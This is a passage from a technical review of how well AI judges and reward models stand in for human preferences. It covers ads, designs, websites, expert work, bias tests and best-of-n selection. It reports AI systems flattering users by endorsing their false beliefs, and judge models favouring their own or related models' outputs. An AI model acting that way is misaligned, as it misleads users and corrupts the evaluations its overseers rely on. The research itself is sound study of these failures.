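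Unstable verdicts also contributed. When the order of the ads was swapped, the eight models changed 31% of their verdicts on average, and Grok 4.1, the steadiest, changed 24%. The models were least stable when asked which ad they would click. On labelled ads, GPT-5.4 changed its answer to that question 52% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Even when verdicts were stable, they could differ from people's. On overall preference with labelled ads, GPT-5.4 changed only 13% of its verdicts but matched people just 55% of the time.

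A better prompt might narrow the gap. The models had to answer all six questions at once, with fewer than 15 words of reasoning for each, and saw no examples of people's choices. People's preferences also followed a fairly simple pattern. Based on the scores above, always choosing the more popular position, without reading the text, would pick the winner in about 62% of unlabelled pairs and 60% of labelled ones. The trained model may have learned little more than this pattern and when people tend to declare ties. If so, a team could use some of its labels to find the pattern and then describe it in the prompt.

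### Matching a panel of designers

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected five votes on each pair, so models can be compared with individual people. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared graphic designs from four image generators. They judged nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Each prompt's four designs make six pairs, which gives 4,320 pairs in total.

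The study tested nine existing systems against the majority of the five designers. Six were open models that can read images, prompted to choose between two designs, and three were specialised image scorers. HPSv2.1, one of the scorers, had the best score at 54.3%, and the best prompted model reached 53.9%. None of the prompted models had more than 33 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

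Much of the prompted models' difficulty came from the order in which the two items appeared. The models judged each pair in both orders, and between 44% and 87% of their verdicts changed with the order. Each of those counted as half right. On the remaining pairs, the models matched the majority 55–66% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then used the designers' votes to train a small head on a frozen two-billion-parameter model, which reached 61.1%. They compare this with 74.1%, which they describe as the ceiling for a single designer. That figure is inflated because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority.

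The shares of each vote split give the correct baseline. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. Using the match rates worked out earlier for a rater who is left out of the majority, a designer matches the other four on

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

or 60% of pairs, with a tie among the other four counting as half a match. (If those ties are dropped, the figure is 64%.)

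The trained head's 61.1% measures agreement with all five designers, while a single designer's 60% measures agreement with the other four. When one designer is left out of a 3–2 split, the other four are tied three times out of five, and any judge then gets half a match. Scoring the head against the same groups of four lowers its result to about 58%, slightly below a designer's.

| Split among five designers | Share of pairs | Left-out designer | Trained head, same target |
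|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 100% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 80% | 60% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 30% | 54% |
| All pairs | 100% | 60% | 58% |

The head and a designer have similar average scores, but the head does much worse when most designers agree. It makes up the difference on 3–2 splits, where the selection effect described earlier lowers the designer's score to 30%. On unanimous pairs, the head contradicts all five designers about a third of the time, so it would be a poor substitute for a designer in catching obvious mistakes.

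A model could score higher than 60%, because a judge that knew what most designers prefer, without unusual tastes of its own, could do better than one designer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a judge would score 76.7% if it were always right on 5–0 and 4–1 splits and guessed on the rest. That is a more useful target, and the head is still well short of it.

The 61.1% is probably also somewhat too high, because it was the best result among several designs that the researchers compared on the validation data. The others scored about 58%. When the researchers added the criterion to the winning design's prompt, its accuracy fell to 58.6%, so some of its advantage may have been luck. If they had set aside a fifth of the pairs for validation, the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

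The same four image generators produced all the designs, so the head could have gained accuracy by recognising the generators that designers usually preferred. The comparison with the nine existing systems also isn't exact, because they were tested on all 4,320 pairs. Even so, the weaker versions of the head beat the best existing system by about four points, which suggests that training on designers' votes helped.

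### Giving judges better evidence

A judge can also fail because it sees less than people do. Someone choosing between two websites will click the buttons, while a typical model judge only reads the code. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, tested how much this matters with 6,858 pairs of AI-built websites. Visitors to Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, had requested each website, tried two versions for one to ten minutes, and voted for one. The researchers removed ties.

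Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, predicted 65.6% of the votes when it saw only the code. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%. Accuracy rose to 69.1% when the model saw a recording of an AI agent using each site for up to 30 steps, such as clicking and typing.

Chi and colleagues also trained a nine-billion-parameter preference model on 20,160 earlier votes. With recordings, it reached 70.2% according to one part of the paper and 70.8% according to another. Training therefore added one or two points over the best prompted judge, less than the 3.5 points that judge had gained from better evidence. But screenshots and recordings made no significant difference for a second prompted judge, GPT-5.6 Luna.

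Accuracy also depends on the quality of the recordings. In a separate experiment on games, a larger preference model scored 71.4% with the kind of recordings it had trained on. When a weaker agent made the recordings, accuracy fell to 68.7%, below the 69.8% that a model of the same size achieved from code alone. A team that switches to a weaker agent after training could therefore lose the whole benefit of using recordings.

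Each pair has only one vote, so it's unclear how much better a judge could do. If visitors were as consistent as the labelers in OpenAI's summary study, even a perfect judge would predict only about 83% of their votes. Casual visitors may well be less consistent than trained labelers, which would lower that limit.

### Expert work

Model judges are most attractive when human judgements are expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked experts to compare AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. The work included legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs, and comparisons took more than an hour on average. OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

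Agreement between the grader and experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts, so a tie and a win score 0.5. A grader that called everything a tie would therefore score at least 50%.

Both figures measure agreement with individual experts, so they are comparable. But the five-point gap in agreement implies a larger gap in accuracy, because errors in the experts' verdicts pull both figures towards 50%. If we ignore ties and assume that errors are independent, an expert would be right 82% of the time and the grader 74%.

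Agreement also varies with the model under test, which can't be seen from the average. When the model is weak, the professional's work usually wins, so experts tend to agree with each other and with the grader. GPT-4o beat the professional in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the professional would do well on GPT-4o's work without reading it. The grader agreed with experts less often on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Developers most need to get these comparisons right, because they show whether the newest models have caught up with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that models often favour their own responses, which could affect a grader based on GPT-5.

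The result can also depend on which experts judge the work. When other experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work better than the professional's in 23% of their ratings. OpenAI still recommends expert comparison and doesn't treat the grader as a full substitute. It also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, some of which needed internet access or programming languages that the grader couldn't run.

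Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a newer version of the benchmark, in which a panel of models makes pairwise comparisons on 220 tasks. The firm converts these comparisons into ratings, with one model fixed at 1,600. The 65.7% figure applies only to OpenAI's 2025 grader, so it doesn't measure the panel's accuracy.

### Answers that can be checked

Agreement is much higher when judges only have to check specific requirements. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, applied the same agreement formula to pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria. Its automated grader agreed with experts 96.2% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, so the grader disagreed with an expert 19 times as often as another expert did. The grader made some of its errors by rejecting answers that experts accepted as equivalent, and others by reading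 the code of an interactive product without running it.

Chi and colleagues found a similar problem with games, where a requirement can have a clear answer and still be hard to check from the code. They collected 412 requirements, such as that a player must be able to stand on a platform, and recorded whether each one worked. Judges that only read the code identified 63% of the broken requirements, compared with 71% for judges that also played the game. Both recognised more than 90% of the working ones.

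RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares trained and prompted judges on questions that mostly have better-defined answers. It covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions, among other skills. On most questions, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%.

When the benchmark was released, the best prompted model and the best trained preference model both scored about 77%. A few weeks later, the eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 84.1% after training on 26 million pairs that people and models had selected and labelled together. With enough training pairs, then, a small preference model could beat much larger prompted models even on questions with clear answers. These scores are from 2025, and general models have improved a lot since then, so either kind of judge could be ahead now.

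### Why the winner varies

The number of training labels doesn't predict how far a trained model will beat a prompted one.

| Pairs | Human labels or pairs used for training | Lead over best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Ads without a label | about 7,400 judgements | 5.4 points |
| Ads with a label | about 7,400 judgements | 2.4 points |
| Graphic designs | at most 4,320 pairs, five votes each | 7.2 points |
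| Websites | 20,160 votes | 1–2 points |

The relevance of the labels matters more than their number. HPSv2.1 was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-made images, yet it scored 54.3% on graphic designs, well below a head trained on a few thousand of the designers' own pairs. Its training images were mostly photographic in style, and people judge such images on things like realistic anatomy. In a poster, readable type and a clear layout matter more.

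Extra labels still help within one task. The earlier studies of summaries and assistants found that doubling the data added about one point of accuracy. If the same holds for websites, cutting the 20,160 votes to about 5,000 would remove most or all of the trained model's lead. A team with only about 5,000 votes might do better to work on giving a prompted judge more evidence.

Prompting works best when someone can put the preference into words. Bai and colleagues could ask for the more harmless reply, and a general model could already interpret that roughly as intended. But in the advertising study, the researchers learned only from people's votes that a "Sponsored" label changes where people want the ad, so they could not have told the judges beforehand. Personal or local preferences can be similarly hard to specify. A general model may recognize good typography without being able to predict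 which trade-offs a particular group of designers will make.

Questions with right answers also favour general models, because a model that gets better at mathematics or programming can spot more mistakes without any new human labels. Size helped much less with design, where the versions of Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 53.0%, 53.9% and 53.6% against the designers' majority. The largest version was less affected by the order in which the two designs were shown, but it was less accurate on the pairs where order made no difference. These are all fairly small models from one family, so a much stronger model might still do better.

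A trained model has an advantage when the test closely resembles its training data. The advertising study used different conversations for training and testing, but the same group of people judged both. A model can therefore learn how readily this group declares a tie, which accounts for its whole lead over GPT-5.4. A new group of raters might use ties differently. The website study was a harder test because its votes came from a later period, when AI models were building more advanced sites. The trained model's lead was smallest there, though this may also be because the prompted judge was given better evidence.

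### How many pairs a comparison needs

Two judges with similar accuracy can be right on different pairs, which makes a small difference in their accuracy hard to measure. The significance tests that Ai and colleagues report imply that exactly one of GPT-5.4 and the trained model was right 41% of the time on unlabelled ads. The figure was 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the trained model on labelled ads.

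If exactly one judge is right on 35% of pairs, the difference in accuracy measured on *n* pairs has a standard error of about √(0.35 / *n*). A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need roughly this many labelled pairs:

| True difference in accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 270 |
| 5 points | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 6,900 |

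The pairs should come from different prompts, because pairs from the same conversation add less information. By this estimate, the 6,858 website pairs are just enough to detect a two-point lead. A team with 300 labelled pairs can tell whether a prompted judge is far behind a trained one, but it can't reliably choose between two judges that differ by a few points.

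## Finding the systematic errors of judges

An agreement rate shows how often a judge differs from people, but not whether its errors favour one kind of answer. Random errors largely cancel out over many pairs, while errors in one direction add up.

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and people prefer A's answer on 550 of them. B usually writes more.

| | A's answer is longer | B's answer is longer |
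|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 350 | 200 |
| People prefer B | 50 | 400 |

Suppose people prefer A in 550 of 1,000 pairs and B in the other 450. A judge that makes random mistakes on a quarter of the pairs picks A about 525 times (75% of 550 plus 25% of 450), so A's lead shrinks but A still wins. A second judge always picks the longer answer. It also agrees with people on 750 pairs, but it picks A only 400 times, so B wins easily. With 10,000 pairs, the margin of error would be about 1 point. The first judge's 52.5% would then be clearly above half, and the second judge's 40% would be just as precise but would still wrongly put B ahead.

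A simple test is to compare how often people and the judge pick the longer answer. People pick it on 75% of these pairs and the second judge on 100%. The first judge picks it on only 62.5%, which looks like a dislike of long answers. In fact, random errors pull any such rate towards 50%. If people pick answers with some feature at a rate *h*, and a judge matches people at a rate *r* with errors unrelated to the feature, the judge's expected rate is

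r × h + (1 − r) × (1 − h)

Random errors can therefore make a judge's preference look weaker than people's. They can't make it stronger or reverse it.

### Length and formatting

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured the length bias of model judges relative to people. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less than people did, but they may still have a length bias that is hidden by random errors.

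Newer models also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising physicians. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after controlling for who wrote them and where they appeared. Some of this preference may be deserved, since a longer answer can cover more.

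One way to check whether a judge gives undeserved credit for length is to collect pairs in which people chose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) did this with real arena votes, using pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores zero on this test. But a judge could score 100% by always picking the shorter one, so it also needs testing on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

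A common remedy is to add length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = σ(score of A − score of B + c × difference in length)

The analyst fits *c* along with the scores, then sets the difference in length to zero to estimate which would win at equal length. This can remove too much, because people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study of two methods that made trained models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. If human labels are available, it is better to estimate *c* for people too, and remove only the difference between the two estimates.

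### Errors learned from people and errors added by models

A judge may favour long or heavily formatted answers because its human raters did, or because training exaggerated a slight pattern in their choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by using GPT-4o to rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The study compared their majority choices with those of four trained preference models and three prompted judges.

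The trained models' preference for lists seems to come from people. In a sample of the models' training data, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other response had none. On the rewritten pairs, the models chose the list about as often as people did.

People had chosen the response with more jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training data, but the trained models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the rewritten jargon pairs. They did equally badly on vagueness. Jargon may be another surface feature that happens to accompany good answers in ordinary data.

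Comparing a model judge with people can expose errors that the model adds, but not errors that it learned from people. Finding those requires a different standard, such as checked facts, expert judgments, or what happened after someone followed the advice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the trained models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, added it to the rejected response, and trained the model to prefer the other. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not overvalued those features before this training. Developers should therefore measure each bias before training against it.

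### Flattery of the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. In the best-known early study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants in 2023. They also found, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts, that human preference data tended to favour responses that matched the user's views over accurate ones. This suggested that assistants learn sycophancy partly from their raters.

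*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this explanation using three sets of human preferences and a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the effect varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. People do sometimes reward flattery, but simply counting agreeable responses overstates how often they do.

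The three prompted judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is around 10 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The trained models chose flattery slightly less often than people did, so in this test only the prompted judges added a bias toward it. Newer judges may behave differently.

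A team can test whether its judge follows the user's opinion by changing only that opinion. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the two replies are "Canberra" and "Sydney". The judge sees the question once with the user leaning towards Canberra and once towards Sydney. A judge that switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney" is following the user. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends this kind of test, with separate measures of agreement and correctness. For factual questions, an easy precaution is to remove the user's opinion before the judge sees the prompt. This doesn't work for personal advice, where a good reply must take the user's views into account.

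### Preference for a judge's own text

A judge that often picks its own model's answers may be biased, or the answers may be good. To separate these explanations, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. The judges saw the answers without names and in random order.

Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. These ranks can be turned into pairwise results, because an answer ranked third of eight has beaten the five ranked below it.

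| Model | Wins over rivals, judged by itself | Wins over rivals, judged by the others | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30% | 20% | 0.73 |

The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about average, but Sol ranked them above those of nine in ten rivals. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only about one place higher than the other judges did, but they already ranked them second on average, which left little room for a larger gain.

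Scores could have hidden Terra's preference for its own answers. On a five-point scale, Terra gave them 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet it still ranked them above almost everything else. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still favor them by scoring its rivals' answers even lower.

Removing the scoring criteria left the effect about the same, at 1.26 places. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions, so hiding names does not fix it. The result depends on who judges, but physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not yet show which judges are right.

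Judges can also favour related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers in both orders. No judge evaluated its own answers. How much more a judge supports its own family than other families depends partly on how good that family's answers are. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak.

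Comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers gave a different result. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, an advantage of 7.6 points in both cases. The advantage was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The advantage remained when the analysis accounted for which answers people preferred.

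Familiarity may explain much of the judges' bias toward text from their own model family. The judges gave each token of that text about twice the probability they gave tokens of text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated bias by 61%.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports the idea that writing style contributes to judges' preference for their own output. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so the sets didn't reflect any model's writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, they no longer preferred their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

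The effect also doesn't always appear. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores of the same answers and found no significant preference in any of three model families. A team should therefore test the judges it plans to use, or choose judges unrelated to the systems being compared. Giving each family equal weight in a panel is less reliable, because a system whose family is represented on the panel can still have an advantage over one whose family isn't.

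### Searching for unknown errors

All these tests require someone to suspect an error first. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) looked for errors automatically. The researchers collected 27,734 pairs with human choices, leaving out questions with a single right answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs.

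1. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's.
2. A small neural network broke these differences down into 32 recurring features.
3. A language model described each feature from its five strongest examples, and another model checked the description on 100 new pairs. Eighteen descriptions passed.
4. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning at equal length, separately for people and for each judge.

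The judges agreed with people on 68–70.5% of pairs. They also chose the second answer more often than the first, although the order was random. Claude chose it 61% of the time and the others 52–53%. Judging each pair in both orders would reveal this error.

The other differences would have been harder to guess. All three judges favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty. Both the judges and people favoured answers about emotions and empathy over answers about personal growth and resilience, but the judges did so more strongly. Random errors can't explain either result, because they would weaken a preference rather than reverse or strengthen it. Claude and GPT-5.1 were also less likely than people to reward an answer that fulfilled a harmful request, a difference that a developer may well want.

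GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. It may favor its own model family, but the other judges might also like those responses more than people do. Comparing how all three judged the same responses would help show which explanation is right.

The study also tested GPT-5.1 on academic and legal advice from Reddit, where its choices matched users' preferences about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.1 may systematically choose the advice that Reddit users dislike, but accidentally reversed labels would produce the same result, so the labels need checking before anyone relies on this finding.

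### People and judges on data analysis

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied longer pieces of work. Visitors to its website submit a dataset and a question, and two AI agents each produce a full report with code, figures and conclusions. The visitor votes without knowing which models did the work. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models, and Claude Opus 5 came first.

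When voters gave reasons, the most common were that the winning report was more complete (61%), was more accurate (48%) and had better charts (32%). Reports with more words won 68% of the time, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for the models and other features. More figures, more tables and longer running times each still predicted a win.

The researchers then gave 500 of the pairs to GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, which agreed with the human votes 66.2%, 67.2% and 66.6% of the time. The table shows how often people and the judges chose the report with a given feature. The last column shows the judges' expected rate if their disagreements with people were unrelated to that feature. It is calculated by applying the formula from the start of this section to the judges' average agreement.

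| Feature | People | Judges' average | Expected from unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | 45.8% |

Sun, Huang and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where people favoured figures and pages by 13.0 and 11.3 points more than the judges did. But unrelated errors would produce almost exactly the same gaps, so these rows are weak evidence that the judges undervalue visual presentation. The last three rows are stronger evidence of a real difference, because the judges favoured reports with more tool calls, more files and longer running times even more than people did. The judges also stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support in their written explanations.

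On 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report on 15 (40.5%), while the three judges chose it on 29, 25 and 29. In one case, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, but two of the judges explained that the other report handled incomplete survival data properly and didn't treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

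This is weak evidence that people let good charts outweigh mistakes, because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. Their final choices would tend to follow those assessments, which could have been wrong. The human result is also consistent with chance, since the margin of error on 37 pairs is about 16 points. An independent statistician would need to check the reports to show whether the people or the judges chose better.

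Replacing people with judges also changed the ranking of the 12 models. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with Claude's ranking, 0.54 with MiMo's and 0.46 with GPT's. Each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 pairs, so a different group of users would probably have produced a somewhat different ranking too.

### Errors that judges share with the systems they judge

A judge can't catch a mistake it would make itself. Suppose systems A and B each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. The judge recognises every right answer, but it also accepts 15 of A's wrong answers and only 3 of B's. It will score A at 85% and B at 73%, even though both are 70% accurate.

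*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. When a model served as the judge, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underestimated stronger models because it rejected right answers that it didn't know.

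*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models directly. Its measure resembles kappa, but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from the two models' accuracies alone. It also uses the probabilities the models give each option, so two nearly undecided models don't count as opposites if they lean different ways.

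One study compared 9 judge models with 39 other models. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the study controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Choosing a judge from another company may not remove this bias, because judges also gave higher marks to similar models from other families. Similarity also increased as models became more capable.

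### Errors that judges share with each other

The judges in Wedgwood and colleagues' study agreed with each other about 82% of the time, but with people only about 70% of the time. Either shared errors among the judges or noisy human choices could produce this pattern. For example, if each judge were right 90% of the time, each human choice were right 75% of the time, and all errors were independent, the judges would agree with each other on 82% of pairs and with people on 70%. Telling the two explanations apart requires several human labels per pair.

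Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges scored how comprehensive each step of the analysis was, from 1 to 5, using the Court's reasoning as a reference. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the model judges and 0.09 among the students. The model judges' scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33.

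Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. However, the students' average is itself a poor yardstick. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would then correlate with this average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. The best judge reached about two-thirds of that limit and the worst about one-third.

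The students' alpha was also low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale, and students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Asking them to choose between two analyses might have given clearer results. On conciseness, the judges agreed no more than the students did (0.08 against 0.11). The study gives good reason not to treat agreement among judges as proof of accuracy, but it can't show how inaccurate the judges were.

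*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives stronger evidence of shared errors because it had 100 human labels for every item, so the majority label was much less noisy. Its main task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

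which gives the estimate of about two mentioned earlier (2.2 for nine judges). At this correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The judges' errors overlapped about as much on 1,000 pairwise comparisons from RewardBench, where their majority vote was 92.7% accurate and the best single judge reached 95.5%.

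Choosing judges from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. In the nine-judge study, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and keeping only one judge per family didn't make the panel more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge set-ups to check product labels, and their errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The whole panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed each judge alone.

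A panel can still balance out errors that its members don't share, such as each judge's preference for its own text. But a large panel is rarely worth the cost, since five judges captured 90% of the independence available from nine. A team with labelled pairs can measure how often candidate judges make the same mistakes and choose a few accurate ones with little overlap. Those pairs need several human labels each. If a pair has only one label and it is wrong, all the judges that got the pair right will appear to share an error.

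## Checking a proxy before it selects or trains outputs

Developers use judges and preference models to rank AI systems, to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, and to supply the reward for training a model. A proxy can work well for one of these uses and badly for another, so each use needs its own check.

### Ranking systems

Ranking tolerates errors better than any other use because, as shown earlier, random errors shrink a system's lead without reversing it. Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's on 60% of prompts, and a judge with random errors picks the answer people prefer 60% of the time. The judge will choose A on only 52% of prompts, but over 10,000 prompts A will still come first almost every time.

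But a developer who used the same judge to choose which of the two answers to show each user would show the worse one 40% of the time. Always showing A's answer would do just as well.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows the same gap in real data, comparing judges with human votes on 20 chatbots. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 65.7% of individual votes, and its ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a different prompt, matched 65.3% of votes, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.85. Since the two were almost equally accurate on single pairs, Claude's errors probably favoured particular chatbots more, and errors of that kind don't cancel out when many comparisons are combined into a ranking.

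### Picking the best answer to one prompt

Landesberg tested selection with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from similar Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores released with the data, which many teams would consider good enough.

Software then picked the answer with GPT-5's highest score for each prompt, breaking ties at random. Landesberg measures the benefit as recovery:

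recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of perfect picks − quality of random picks)

GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible improvement. It picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random picks.

The overall correlation of 0.47 was misleading because it mostly reflected differences between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got weak ones. GPT-5 could often tell these prompts apart, but that doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences within prompts made up 26% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 19% of the variation in the reference scores, so agreement within prompts contributed 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06 of the overall correlation.

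Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation ranks these judges in the same order as recovery does, so it can help a team choose between judges tested on the same answers. It is much less useful for predicting how much a judge will improve the picks. The reference scores were also not fresh human votes, and GPT-5.2's large lead may partly reflect its resemblance to whatever produced them.

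Easy test cases make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though it was no better than before at telling similar answers apart. Rescaling the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges, but it had almost no effect on recovery because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

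The evidence that pairwise judging helps is mixed. With two answers to choose from, asking GPT-5 to compare them raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four answers and all six comparisons, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The four-answer tests are too small to measure the size of the effect, since GPT-5's 79.8% is far from its 21.0% on the full set. A team that plans to choose among four answers should test its judge on sets of four.

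### Predicting the results of training

The surest way to test a reward model is to train a language model with it and have people judge the results, but this is slow and expensive. Frick and colleagues looked for cheaper tests that predict the outcome. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Each of these prompts has 32 answers from the same model, so the reward model has to pick out the correct ones from similar attempts.

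The benchmark calculates 12 metrics, seven from the votes and five from the checkable answers. To find out which ones matter, the researchers ran the whole process with nine reward models:

1. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored the answers. Its favourite became the chosen answer, and a randomly drawn rank determined the rejected one.
3. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.
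4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

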